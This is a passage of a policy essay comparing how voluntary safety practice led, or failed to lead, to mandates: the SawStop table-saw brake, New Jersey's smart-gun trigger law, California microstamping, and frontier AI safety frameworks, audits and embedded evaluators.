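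Manufacturers also doubted that a light saw could withstand the force of stopping a blade so quickly. SawStop eventually sold a 68-pound model, which met the proposed limit in CPSC's test. The agency's engineers also attached a SawStop brake to a 33-pound battery-powered saw and triggered it by remote control. The saw jumped about an inch and was undamaged, so its frame could take the force, but the engineers had not tested whether the saw could detect a finger or limit the depth of a cut.

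By 2017, even some opponents of a mandate considered the technology's feasibility settled. Mohorovic (2017) wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Joseph P. Mohorovic on the Commission's Proposed Mandatory Rule* that he had voted no "precisely because technology is available to consumers". He argued that people who wanted the brake could buy it, and that people who preferred a cheaper saw knew a spinning blade was dangerous. On this view, voluntary adoption makes a mandate less necessary.

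Adler replied that people often misjudge risks they think they can control, and that others pay about $1 billion a year of the resulting costs through insurance and taxes. Both points have some merit. But the people who use the saws bear most of the harm, so the case for overriding their choice depends heavily on whether they understand the risk of injury.

### What the rule would cost

The cheapest table saws sold for about $139 in 2023, while SawStop's cheapest cost $900. CPSC expected the price of the cheapest saws to more than double, to at least $400. According to NC Chamber's *Proposed Regulation Would Impose Undue Burden on Manufacturers, Retailers and Consumers*, the rule would add around $1,000 to the price of an average saw. CPSC estimated an increase of $285 to $700 for bench saws, by far the most common type.

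Some of those priced out might keep an old saw or build one at home from a handheld circular saw, which Mohorovic considered far more dangerous. CPSC acknowledged that these substitutes would reduce the benefits but could not say by how much. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2024), which represents small businesses within the federal government, warned that most, if not all, small manufacturers would leave the market. Seven of the 23 companies selling table saws in the United States were small.

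### Patents and the fear of a monopoly

Patents could stop a company from selling such a saw even if it was able to build one. A second company, Bosch, showed that the measure was feasible by developing a saw that used an explosive charge to pull the blade out of the way without damaging it. The saw did about as well as SawStop's in CPSC's tests. SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which found that Bosch had infringed two of SawStop's patents and in January 2017 barred the Bosch saw from import.

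SawStop promised in its petition to charge other manufacturers no more than 8 percent of a saw's wholesale price, and later promised to license the technology to anyone once a rule was in place. CPSC staff estimated in 2017 that this fee would add $37 to $57 to the price of a typical bench saw. But Stuart (2024) reported in a tool blog post, *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech*, that several rivals' comments to CPSC supported the allegation that SawStop had refused them licenses.

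Even with licenses available, a mandate could make manufacturers depend on a competitor and pay it for every saw they sold. Miller and Yarborough testified that the 2017 proposal would give SawStop a legally enforced monopoly. SawStop's petition could also look like an attempt to raise its rivals' costs.

CPSC answered that its rule specified only the depth of the cut, so companies could meet it however they liked. It also proposed to give them three years to comply, instead of the usual maximum of 180 days, partly so that alternatives could develop. But this flexibility helps only if companies can find another legal and affordable method. In 2023 the alternatives were Bosch's banned saw and a system from the Austrian company Felder, which was available only on a saw costing over $25,000.

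In a statement attached to CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2023), Commissioner Richard Trumka noted that Bosch and three other large toolmakers had worked on the technology together and might all have rights to the results. He suspected that manufacturers had more options than they admitted, and he wrote to the companies to ask whether they had those rights.

In February 2024 SawStop tried to remove the objection by promising to give up US Patent 9,724,840 on the day the rule took effect (SawStop 2024). It said opponents had called that patent their key obstacle. Taken literally, the offer would have left the patent in force during the three years allowed for competitors to redesign their saws.

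The offer did not persuade the two commissioners who were most worried about a monopoly. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (Feldman and Dziak, 2024) pointed out that SawStop owned more than 100 patents and had offered only one, on the condition that CPSC imposed the mandate. At a hearing, SawStop's chief executive had twice passed up the chance to commit to licensing the others on fair terms. That May, SawStop sued Felder, the competitor CPSC had cited as evidence of an alternative, over three other patents. SawStop was entitled to enforce them, but the lawsuit badly weakened its claim that it was not a gatekeeper.

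### A jury requires what the agency had not

The brake had legal consequences even though no regulation required it. In April 2005 Carlos Osorio, who installed hardwood floors, severely injured his hand on a Ryobi bench saw that his employer had bought for $179. He sued, arguing that the saw was defective because it lacked technology like SawStop's. Testifying for Osorio, Gass said that he had shown the technology to Ryobi in 2000 and that it would add less than $150 to the price. The jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million.

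The federal appeals court in Boston upheld the verdict in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc* (Torruella, 2011). Ryobi had argued that a saw with the brake would be heavier and more expensive, and so a different kind of product. The court held that under Massachusetts law the jury could weigh those drawbacks against the danger and the feasibility of a safer design. The jury had found Osorio 35 percent at fault, but this did not reduce the award because Ryobi was liable for breach of warranty as well as negligence.

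The court did not require proof that anyone already sold a small saw with the brake. SawStop had been selling saws for only five months when Osorio was hurt, and its first model was an industrial saw. As in the tugboat case, a company could be liable for omitting a precaution that most of its industry also omitted. SawStop's work still mattered because it gave the jury a real design to consider.

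Fear of liability may also discourage companies from adopting safety measures they can afford. Osorio alleged that manufacturers had avoided the brake because they understood that if one adopted it, the others would be easier to sue. Trumka thought companies feared that selling a safer model would expose them to lawsuits over their other saws.

The verdict did not make the brake common. By 2023, only three companies had ever sold saws with such a system in the United States. The Power Tool Institute estimated that redesign and retooling would cost each manufacturer $2 million to $10 million, so a company might prefer to risk an occasional verdict of $1.5 million. (Gass put SawStop's own tooling costs at $700,000 for its first bench saw.)

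### Why no mandate followed

About two decades of successful sales by SawStop did not lead to a mandate, partly because patents helped keep the company almost alone in the market. Without the patents, Bosch might still be selling its saw in the United States, and CPSC could have pointed to real competition. But Mohorovic's argument about consumer choice would have applied even if anyone could copy the brake for free.

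Manufacturers opposed a mandate throughout. Underwriters Laboratories, which maintains the voluntary standard, put proposals to require the technology to a vote in 2015 and 2016, and industry participants voted them down. Majorities of the Commission still went ahead with rulemaking in 2017 and 2023. Opposition also came from the public. Of the roughly 1,600 comments on the 2011 notice, 92 percent opposed a mandate, and the opponents of the 2017 proposal included hobbyists who owned SawStop saws.

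The agency's statute slowed the process. Before issuing a rule, CPSC must find that the voluntary standard is inadequate or that companies won't follow it, that the benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs, and that no less burdensome requirement would be enough. Its staff spent years on injury studies, two of which proved unreliable. But the agency had drafted the necessary findings by 2017, so the statute did not prevent a rule. A court might still have rejected one later.

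The change of administration in January 2025 led directly to the withdrawal. Feldman, who had cast the only vote against the 2023 proposal, became acting chairman. In August, CPSC (2025) announced that it would drop the rule, and Feldman criticized regulations that raised costs or gave foreign competitors an unfair advantage. (A German company had bought SawStop.) The only reason given in the formal notice (Federal Register, 2025) is that the Commission no longer intends to issue a final rule. Unlike the airbag rule, whose revocation NHTSA had to defend, the table saw rule had never been made final.

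CPSC (2026) later counted the withdrawal among its achievements, saying the rule would have mandated a single patented technology. The claim is wrong, because the text set only a performance limit, but the rule might have worked almost that way in its first few years.

A new administration could easily drop the proposal because earlier ones had taken so long and left it unfinished. Even the majority that approved the 2023 version had 15 months to finish it and did not. NHTSA finished its stability control rule much faster, when most carmakers already planned to comply. CPSC had one main adopter, so it had to deal with disputes about prices, small saws and patents. Wider adoption would have made these disputes much easier to settle.

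## Smart guns and a law that made the first sale trigger a mandate

The CPSC spent more than 20 years deciding what to conclude from one company's saw. In 2002 New Jersey tried to settle the same kind of question in advance for handguns that only their owners could fire. It passed a trigger law, under which a mandate takes effect automatically once a product is on sale or an official certifies that a technology is available. According to Giffords, a gun control group, the law stayed in force until 2019, but the mandate never took effect because no gun on the market qualified. By then even the law's main sponsor thought it had held the technology back.

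### How the trigger worked

A personalized handgun, or smart gun, has a built-in lock that recognizes its user, for instance by a fingerprint or a radio chip in a ring or watch. Supporters hope these guns will prevent accidents involving children, suicides with a relative's gun, and crimes with stolen guns.

The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning the sale of handguns* required the state attorney general to report every six months on whether personalized handguns were available. They counted as available once one manufacturer had delivered one production model, not a prototype, to a licensed dealer or wholesaler in any state, even if nobody bought the gun.

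To qualify, the gun also had to have a lock that was part of its original design and hard to deactivate, and it had to be one that "may only be fired by an authorized or recognized user". The attorney general had to find that it met the reliability standards the manufacturer used for its ordinary handguns, or the industry's standards if the manufacturer had none. The statute set no condition on price, supply or the number of models, so in principle one expensive model could have become the only new handgun that most people in New Jersey could buy.

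Press accounts give either 30 months or three years from the first sale to the ban. The statute's clock actually started with the attorney general's report. On the first day of the 24th month after it, the attorney general had to order the State Police to list the approved guns, and the police had up to six months to do so. The ban began on the first day of the sixth month after dealers got the list. That makes about 30 months if the police finished the list at once, and about 36 if they took all the time allowed. (The Cato Institute analyst Kopel (2014) counted the 24 months and the final six, which gives the usual figure of 30.)

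From then on, dealers could sell only personalized or antique handguns, with exceptions for the police, the military and competitive shooters. People could keep the guns they already owned.

### The Armatix iP1

In 2014 the German company Armatix tried to bring the iP1 to the United States. The .22 caliber pistol fired only when it was close to a matching wristwatch. One shop in California and one in Maryland announced that they would stock it. According to MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide*, both shops then got a flood of angry calls and messages from people who thought the New Jersey law violated the Second Amendment. Andy Raymond, co-owner of the Maryland shop, had hoped to sell the gun to people who worried about their children finding one. He received several death threats. Both shops quickly dropped their plans to sell the pistol.

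That May, the Brady Center, a gun control group, sued New Jersey to make the attorney general issue the required reports, which the group said had stopped in 2003, according to Courthouse News. The *Attorney General’s Report to the Governor and the Legislature* (2014), released in November, concluded that the iP1 was not a personalized handgun. Anyone could fire it when it was within 10 inches of the watch, including an attacker who grabbed the pistol from its owner or took the watch by force. After reaching that conclusion, the attorney general did not examine whether the gun was reliable.

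The attorney general read the definition strictly. The statute named radio tags among the technologies that might qualify, but any gun that uses one has some version of this weakness, because it recognizes the tag and not the person. If the attorney general had read the definition more loosely, and a dealer had taken delivery of the iP1, the ban would have begun in 2017. The trigger was supposed to be automatic, but it depended heavily on one official's judgment.

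The ruling also meant that a gun with a better lock would be more likely to trigger the ban. NRA-ILA (2016), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association (NRA), warned that Armatix's next model, the iP9, might trigger it because it would use a fingerprint reader. A company that improved its lock could therefore expect more opposition.

### The 2019 replacement

The main sponsor, state senator Loretta Weinberg, conceded in 2014 that the mandate had become an obstacle to smart guns. She offered to repeal it if the NRA publicly agreed not to obstruct the technology, but got no reply. Governor Chris Christie later vetoed a milder bill that would have required dealers to stock smart guns, as New Jersey 101.5's *Christie vetoes gun bills* reported. His successor signed a similar bill in July 2019.

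The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning personalized handguns* (2019) repealed the ban and set up a seven-member commission to write standards and keep a roster of approved models. The first gun to join the roster still triggers a mandate, but a much smaller one. Within 60 days, every dealer must offer at least one listed model alongside its ordinary guns. A first violation brings a fine of up to $500, and a third brings a six-month license suspension. The act also loosened the definition of a personalized handgun, which now has to be only "reasonably resistant" to being fired by the wrong person.

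The commission has moved slowly. The New Jersey Governor's Office's *Governor Murphy Announces Appointments to Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission* (2021) named four of its members, and the commission began meeting in 2022. The Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission's *Performance Standards and Qualifying Criteria Resolution* (2023) lets only a gun's manufacturer, its authorized distributor or dealer, or someone with the consent of one of them apply to add the gun to the roster. A manufacturer that sells only directly to customers can therefore keep its gun off the roster by not applying.

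Biofire, a Colorado startup, sells a 9mm pistol that recognizes fingerprints and faces. In *Guest Testimony of Kai Kloepfer* (2025), its founder, Kloepfer, told a Massachusetts commission that he would never submit the gun for approval in New Jersey, because approval would force every gun store in the state to stock it. Biofire might have trouble supplying New Jersey's more than 300 gun stores anyway. In 2023, Kloepfer told The Trace, a news site that covers gun violence, that the company was years away from being able to fill wholesale orders. New Jersey's Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission had considered requiring applicants to show that they could produce enough guns. According to its *Public Session Meeting Minutes* (2023), it decided against this after one member objected that the requirement could keep out good products.

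In July 2023 the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General announced that the commission would next design its tests and application process (*Commission establishes key benchmarks for personalized ‘smart’ handguns*, 2023). The office's undated web page, *Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission (PHAC)*, describes that process as still under way and the first approved gun as yet to come. The stocking requirement therefore appears not to have taken effect.

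### Whether the trigger kept smart guns off the market

An established gunmaker had a financial reason to avoid triggering the 2002 law. Suppose it earned $4 million a year from ordinary handguns in New Jersey and expected a smart gun to earn $1 million a year nationwide. The smart gun would be worth selling if it didn't trigger the mandate. Under the law, though, the company would lose the $4 million, so it would gain overall only if the mandate increased its smart gun earnings in New Jersey by more than $3 million a year. Firms that hide how cheaply they can reduce pollution face a milder form of this problem.

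Biofire sells no ordinary handguns, so a mandate would ban its competitors' products but not its own. SawStop asked for a mandate in a similar position. Kloepfer agrees that a mandate would effectively give Biofire a monopoly until others caught up, but he promises to be the first to fight one. Biofire makes a single $1,500 model for home defense and could not supply a whole state. Its customers are also gun owners, who might not buy from a company they thought was helping to ban other guns. Losing them in the other 49 states could easily cost Biofire more than a mandate in New Jersey would bring in.

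Kloepfer says the 2002 law also scared off investors. He is well placed to know, although opposing mandates is good for his business. But he founded Biofire in 2016, three years before the repeal, so the law did not deter everyone.

The Maryland Handgun Roster Board has to report on smart guns every year, and for several years it had almost nothing to report. By June 2026, three models were on sale in the United States. The board's *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026) notes that this change roughly followed New Jersey's repeal and argues that the timing supports Biofire's view. But the timing fits about as well with the technology simply being slow to develop. Biofire spent more than seven years and tens of millions of dollars on its pistol, so the pistol would probably not have been ready much before 2023 even if New Jersey had never passed a law.

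Some of the board's other findings are hard to explain by the trigger. In the late 1990s a Florida company developed a shotgun that worked with a radio ring. New Jersey's law came later and covered only handguns, but as far as the board knows, the company never sold the shotgun. Colt, Remington and FN all once said they were working on personalized handguns, and none appears to have continued. If the 2002 law had been the main thing stopping them, we might expect at least one to have returned in the seven years since its repeal. (They may still fear a new mandate, and New Jersey's stocking rule is still there.)

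Weak demand would better explain the absence of smart guns. Biometric Update's *Lodestar launches biometric 9mm handgun into skeptical market* cites a Johns Hopkins survey in which only 18 percent of gun owners said they were likely to buy a personalized gun, given the extra cost. Biofire has taken thousands of pre-orders, but manufacturers and importers supplied about 8.1 million handguns to the US market in 2023, so even 10,000 orders would equal only about one in 800 of those. Still, 18 percent of gun owners would be a huge market for a small company if they did buy.

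In the same survey, 70 percent worried, with some reason, that the gun might not work when they needed it. The Trace reports that magnets could disable the iP1's lock, so it might well have failed New Jersey's definition for that reason too. The Maryland board thinks no smart gun has yet proved broadly reliable. One of the three models now on sale, Lodestar's LNK9, comes with advice to charge it every day.

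Hostility to smart guns is harder to separate from hostility to the law. The firearms industry's trade association said in 2014 that it opposed the mandate, not the technology, and the people who called the two shops were angry about the New Jersey law. But gun rights groups resisted Biofire's pistol in 2024, when a sale could no longer trigger a ban. Part of that resistance may be a legacy of the law. Because of it, people with no opinion on smart guns had a good reason to stop the first sale, and they came to see the technology as gun control.

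The law's trigger very likely explains why the two shops gave up so quickly, and it probably reduced investment in smart-gun companies somewhat. It does less to explain why no good product appeared over 17 years. Without the law, Americans might have been able to buy the iP1 in 2014, but few would have had much reason to rely on it.

Weinberg compared her law to the mandates for seat belts and airbags. But no law tied General Motors' early sales of cars with airbags to a future ban on cars without them, so the company could test demand for airbags without risking the rest of its business.

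### Microstamping in California

California tied a mandate to a condition that manufacturers could not prevent by keeping a product off the market. Microstamping engraves a tiny code inside a pistol, usually on the firing pin, which stamps the code onto each cartridge case as the gun fires. Police who find a case at a crime scene can use the code to identify the gun. A 2007 statute required the technology in new pistol models once the state's Department of Justice certified that it was available. The department did so in 2013, but the certification established only that more than one manufacturer could use the technology without patent restrictions. It did not establish that anyone was making such a pistol.

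Gunmakers said they could not comply, and their trade association sued. The California Supreme Court ruled against it in 2018, holding that impossibility may sometimes excuse a person from obeying a statute but does not allow judges to strike the statute down. The court therefore did not have to decide whether anyone could build a compliant pistol. Manufacturers had little reason to find out, because they could go on selling models the state had already approved.

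No state had fully put a microstamping law into practice by the summer of 2025, according to Massachusetts's Special Legislative Commission on Emerging Firearm Technology (2025). California had by then passed a second law, which would bar dealers from selling semiautomatic pistols that lack microstamping from 2028. The ban depends on two official findings. In July 2025 the state found that the technology is viable. By July 2027 it must also decide whether the parts are available at commercially reasonable prices, or whether pistols that have them are on sale.

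The state can pay companies to develop and make the parts, and a dealer or gunsmith can install them, so gunmakers can't block the mandate by refusing to cooperate. A company that makes the parts will want the state to find them available, because the mandate would create a market for them. In New Jersey, the company whose product could trigger the mandate usually had strong reasons to avoid such a finding.

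The Massachusetts commission voted 9–3 to recommend a microstamping mandate that would likewise take effect only after an official finding that the technology was feasible. One of the nine had co-invented the technology, disclosed his financial interest, and opened the patent for others to use. For smart guns, the commission recommended only a sales tax exemption.

### Who declares a measure available

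A trigger law must define what counts as proof that a measure is available. One delivery to a dealer is easy to verify, but it shows only that a product exists. California's newer test also covers price. This makes the test more informative but leaves more to officials' judgment, which gives both sides more to dispute in court.

A legislature could instead wait until several independent companies sell the product before requiring it. That would be better evidence that others can adopt it, and the first company could start selling without triggering the mandate. But if the threshold is three companies, the third faces the same choice Armatix did, and opponents know which company to pressure.

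How much this matters depends on how a mandate would affect the company that triggers it. Suppose a statute required all five AI developers to run misuse filters 30 months after an agency certified that one of them worked. The developer with that filter would already be paying for it, and customers would be unlikely to boycott the company for triggering a requirement on its competitors. It would have good reason to apply for certification, and the other four would have good reason to argue that its filter did not qualify. But if the law also required everyone to match the best filter in use, the ratchet effect could discourage a developer from deploying a better but more expensive one.

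## Published safety frameworks of frontier developers

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Checking whether a company has published one is much easier than deciding whether a qualifying smart gun existed, which New Jersey needed an official to do. About a dozen companies had published a framework by September 2025, when California became the first US state to require one. Governments were asking for such documents before most of the companies wrote them, so this may not be as clear a case of voluntary practice becoming law as it looks.

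### From the first framework to the first laws

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI released a trial version of its own that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments they would publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs close to that deadline.

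The Seoul commitments asked for little outside testing. Companies were to consider the results of evaluations, including independent ones, "as appropriate", wording that one commenter on the blog post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* called "quite soft". Someone from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, wanted the US government to require developers to let groups like SecureBio test models before release.

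The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it leaves most of the detail to a code of practice, which came out in July 2025. Companies that sign the code commit to writing a safety framework. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

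California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Wiener's narrower SB 53 became law a year later and took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

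### What California kept, added and left out

Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that about five to eight developers meet both thresholds.

| Measure | Voluntary practice before SB 53 | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
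|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | About a dozen companies had published one | Required | Required |
| Risk assessment of a new model | Common, but uneven | Required before release | Required before release, with a public summary |
| Reporting serious incidents to the state | No general practice | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Up to each company | Required | Required |
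| Independent audit | Some outside testing, by invitation | Every year | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | No general practice | Required | Not required |
| Special liability for catastrophic harm | None | Yes | No |

SB 53 made the framework and the risk report legal requirements. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) points out that the law also requires openness from developers that had volunteered less information, such as xAI, which critics had faulted for saying little about its safety testing.

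The duty to report incidents and the whistleblower protections went beyond what most developers were doing. Tran traces the concern about whistleblowers partly to May 2024, when OpenAI faced a backlash for pressing departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, so a company's bad practice helped bring about the required protections.

The shutdown requirement and the special liability were dropped, and legislators gave up the audits in negotiations. In California, the requirements that went beyond existing practice therefore survived mainly where they placed little burden on developers.

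According to Brookings, the version of New York's RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The signed version cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million. It still requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days.

The EU code calls for more outside testing than either state does. Signatories are supposed to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. But companies submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, while California requires them to publish theirs.

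### Whether the frameworks led to the laws

The text of SB 53 is good evidence that voluntary practice influenced it. The law requires a "frontier AI framework", which closely resembles the safety frameworks companies had been writing since 2023. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, it said the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Brookings says that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do.

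Wiener had already used voluntary practice as an argument in August 2024, when he answered OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047. He said the bill asked large developers to do what they had already committed to doing, which was to test their models for catastrophic risks. This is nearly the same argument that the invented legislator made in the committee hearing. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

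After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts to recommend what a law should contain. Their June 2025 report called for "targeted interventions". Anthropic summed up the group's approach as "trust but verify", and praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". According to Tran, Wiener revised SB 53 to follow the report more closely. Several people who had opposed SB 1047 then praised the new bill, including Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI.

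The frameworks probably mattered most at this point. Wiener needed a bill that the governor would sign, and he could model it on the companies' own documents, which were hard to call extreme.

However, Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. It already published a framework, so the law would cost it less than it would cost a competitor without one. In the signalling model, this is when a leading firm gains from a mandate. Anthropic said openly that it wanted a "level playing field". Its account of the bill may still be right, but an endorsement from a company that would have had to change a lot would be better evidence that the law was easy to comply with.

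The dates weaken the case that the laws exist because of the companies' frameworks. Wiener published an outline of a frontier safety bill on September 13, 2023, six days before Anthropic published its framework, so neither can have done much to cause the other. When he introduced SB 1047 the following February, only Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and negotiators agreed on its rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, when hardly any company had a framework they could draw on.

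Most of the later adopters also had good reason to expect a mandate. They were keeping a promise made to governments in Seoul, and the AI Act had been in force for six months by the time Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published their frameworks. They resemble the firms that cut pollution shortly before Congress tightened the law, and should not be counted as a dozen independent volunteers whose example persuaded legislators.

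The EU would almost certainly have required some testing and risk reduction even if no company had written a safety framework. California might well have passed a law too, since Wiener was trying to legislate from the start. The early frameworks seem to have changed the content of the laws. Without them, legislators would have had to invent this kind of document themselves, and Newsom would have had less reason to regard it as moderate.

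### Whether anyone doubted that developers could comply

In his published reasons for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Newsom objected that the bill applied stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model would operate in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Tran reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against SB 53, warning of duplicate reporting and harm to innovation, but Brookings says that OpenAI and Google did not oppose it. None of these objections was that a company could not write a safety framework and follow it.

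Experts at the time thought developers could do far more. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 specialists in fields including AI safety, critical infrastructure, and biological and nuclear risks. The survey covered 27 measures, from risk assessments to whistleblower protection, and at least 91 percent of the experts considered each one technically feasible.

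That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Experts mainly rated how effective each measure would be, with the option of marking it as not yet technically feasible. Anyone who left that option unmarked because they had no opinion would apparently count as thinking the measure feasible. Only six people, or 7.9 percent of the sample, worked in industry, where people would know most about what the measures involve. The researchers also favored practices that some companies had already adopted when they chose the 27 measures. The survey is therefore a useful record of what specialists believed in 2024, but it doesn't show whether they would have thought the same about measures that nobody had tried.

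Even so, these results show little serious dispute about feasibility. Ninety-eight percent thought independent audits before release were feasible, and the same share thought so of filters on what goes into and comes out of a model. There was more disagreement about whether these measures would work. Depending on the type of risk, 62 to 87 percent agreed that audits would effectively reduce it, and 51 to 84 percent agreed that filters would.

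Experts in the survey rated audits among the best measures, and almost none thought them impossible, but California left them out of SB 53 a year later. Even if an audit is feasible in principle, there is still the question of what the auditor should look for, which may be getting harder to answer. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, as saying that more powerful models are harder to oversee.

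### When a developer weakens its framework

In supporting SB 53, Anthropic also wrote that without it, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. OpenAI had already revised its framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic then loosened its own framework in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a blog post by thezvi, lists complaints by Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode. Calvin says the third version of the policy abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about the risk. He also says Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker document, a "frontier compliance framework", with no binding provisions on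 models it uses internally. According to the post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including its support for SB 53.

SB 53 did not prevent the change because it sets no minimum for how strict a framework must be. A large developer must publish a framework, review it every year and follow it. If the developer makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

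This makes it harder to break a promise quietly or to stop publishing a framework altogether. But a developer can still drop a promise by announcing the change. If one of the five developers removed a commitment to pause, its competitors, its staff and the legislature would learn of the change and the stated reason for it.

Making the promises enforceable may also discourage companies from making ambitious ones. Suppose a developer wants to promise to stop training if its tests reveal a certain danger, but isn't sure it could accept the consequences of stopping. Breaking a voluntary promise would risk embarrassment, and if the promise were in a document that the attorney general can enforce, the developer would also risk a fine. It can avoid this by promising less, or by putting its more ambitious plans in a separate document. A company with two frameworks can comply with the law by following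 the weaker one, as long as it has designated that one for the purpose.

The fines are probably too small for this to be the main consideration. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that SB 53 fully covers, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of that. A June 2026 draft of federal legislation proposed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported. A violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, which would give companies a much stronger reason to keep their promises and to be careful about what they promise.

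### Evaluators inside the company

California left audits out of SB 53, and the two laws on AI auditors that Newsom signed in September 2026 still do not require them. The new laws regulate who may call themselves an AI auditor. From 2029, auditors who check compliance with state AI laws must register and meet rules on independence. Audits are optional for developers but can help limit their legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

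Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the two laws, told CBS News that the state could not expect industry "to simply grade its own homework". She argued that voluntary practice was inadequate, whereas Wiener argued that companies had already committed to doing what he asked. Both arguments can support a mandate, but only Wiener's depends on the companies' voluntary commitments.

On September 12, three days after Newsom signed the laws, Amodei called on the industry to slow the pace of AI development. The first step of his plan was to have outside evaluators work within AI companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. That month, the leaders of six large technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The accord relied largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits,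 the Associated Press reports. On September 18, Newsom issued an order that sped up the new laws and raised the possibility of state-approved evaluators at frontier companies and a "kill switch" that the government could verify. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill requiring the ability to shut a model down.

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluators on October 15. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction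 as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. METR got considerably better terms and soon published a critical review of Anthropic's risk report. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, where a staff member had wanted a mandate in 2024, now reviews Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks but needs the company's approval to publish.

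Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave. Experts told Reuters they worried about the evaluators' independence for this reason.

The arrangement shows that a frontier developer can give outsiders extensive access and keep operating, but it is weaker evidence that every developer could. If each of the five to eight companies that SB 53 covers took six evaluators, they would need 30 to 48 people with very scarce skills. Anthropic withholds the design of its models partly because evaluators may also work for its competitors. METR keeps the six staff involved separate even from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. A mandate would require enough evaluators to give every company a separate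 team, or other companies would have to accept a greater risk to their trade secrets.

### Anthropic's draft bill

News of a federal bill drafted by Anthropic came out on October 16, a day after the company announced the METR arrangement. The draft would require frontier developers to test their models, publish findings and submit to independent evaluation. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk of catastrophe within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

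Anthropic was clearly asking for a mandate that matches its own practice, but the timing doesn't show that the practice came first. According to *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the company told Reuters that the draft bill reflected a policy proposal it had released earlier in the year, so it was already seeking such a federal law when it gave METR access. SawStop similarly petitioned for a table saw mandate before it had sold a saw.

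The draft is also looser than Anthropic's own arrangement in at least one respect. Clubic reports that Anthropic wants its evaluators to have no stake in the company and no financial dependence on it. The draft would let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that relies on a few developers for most of its income would still have a reason to please them.

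The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and a federal judge would have to agree. No other federal agency could suspend a model. That would matter to Anthropic because the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

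The draft would override some state laws, including California's. In June Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so the draft fits that position only if it counts as strong. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done. He also thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill in the House.

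### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate talks

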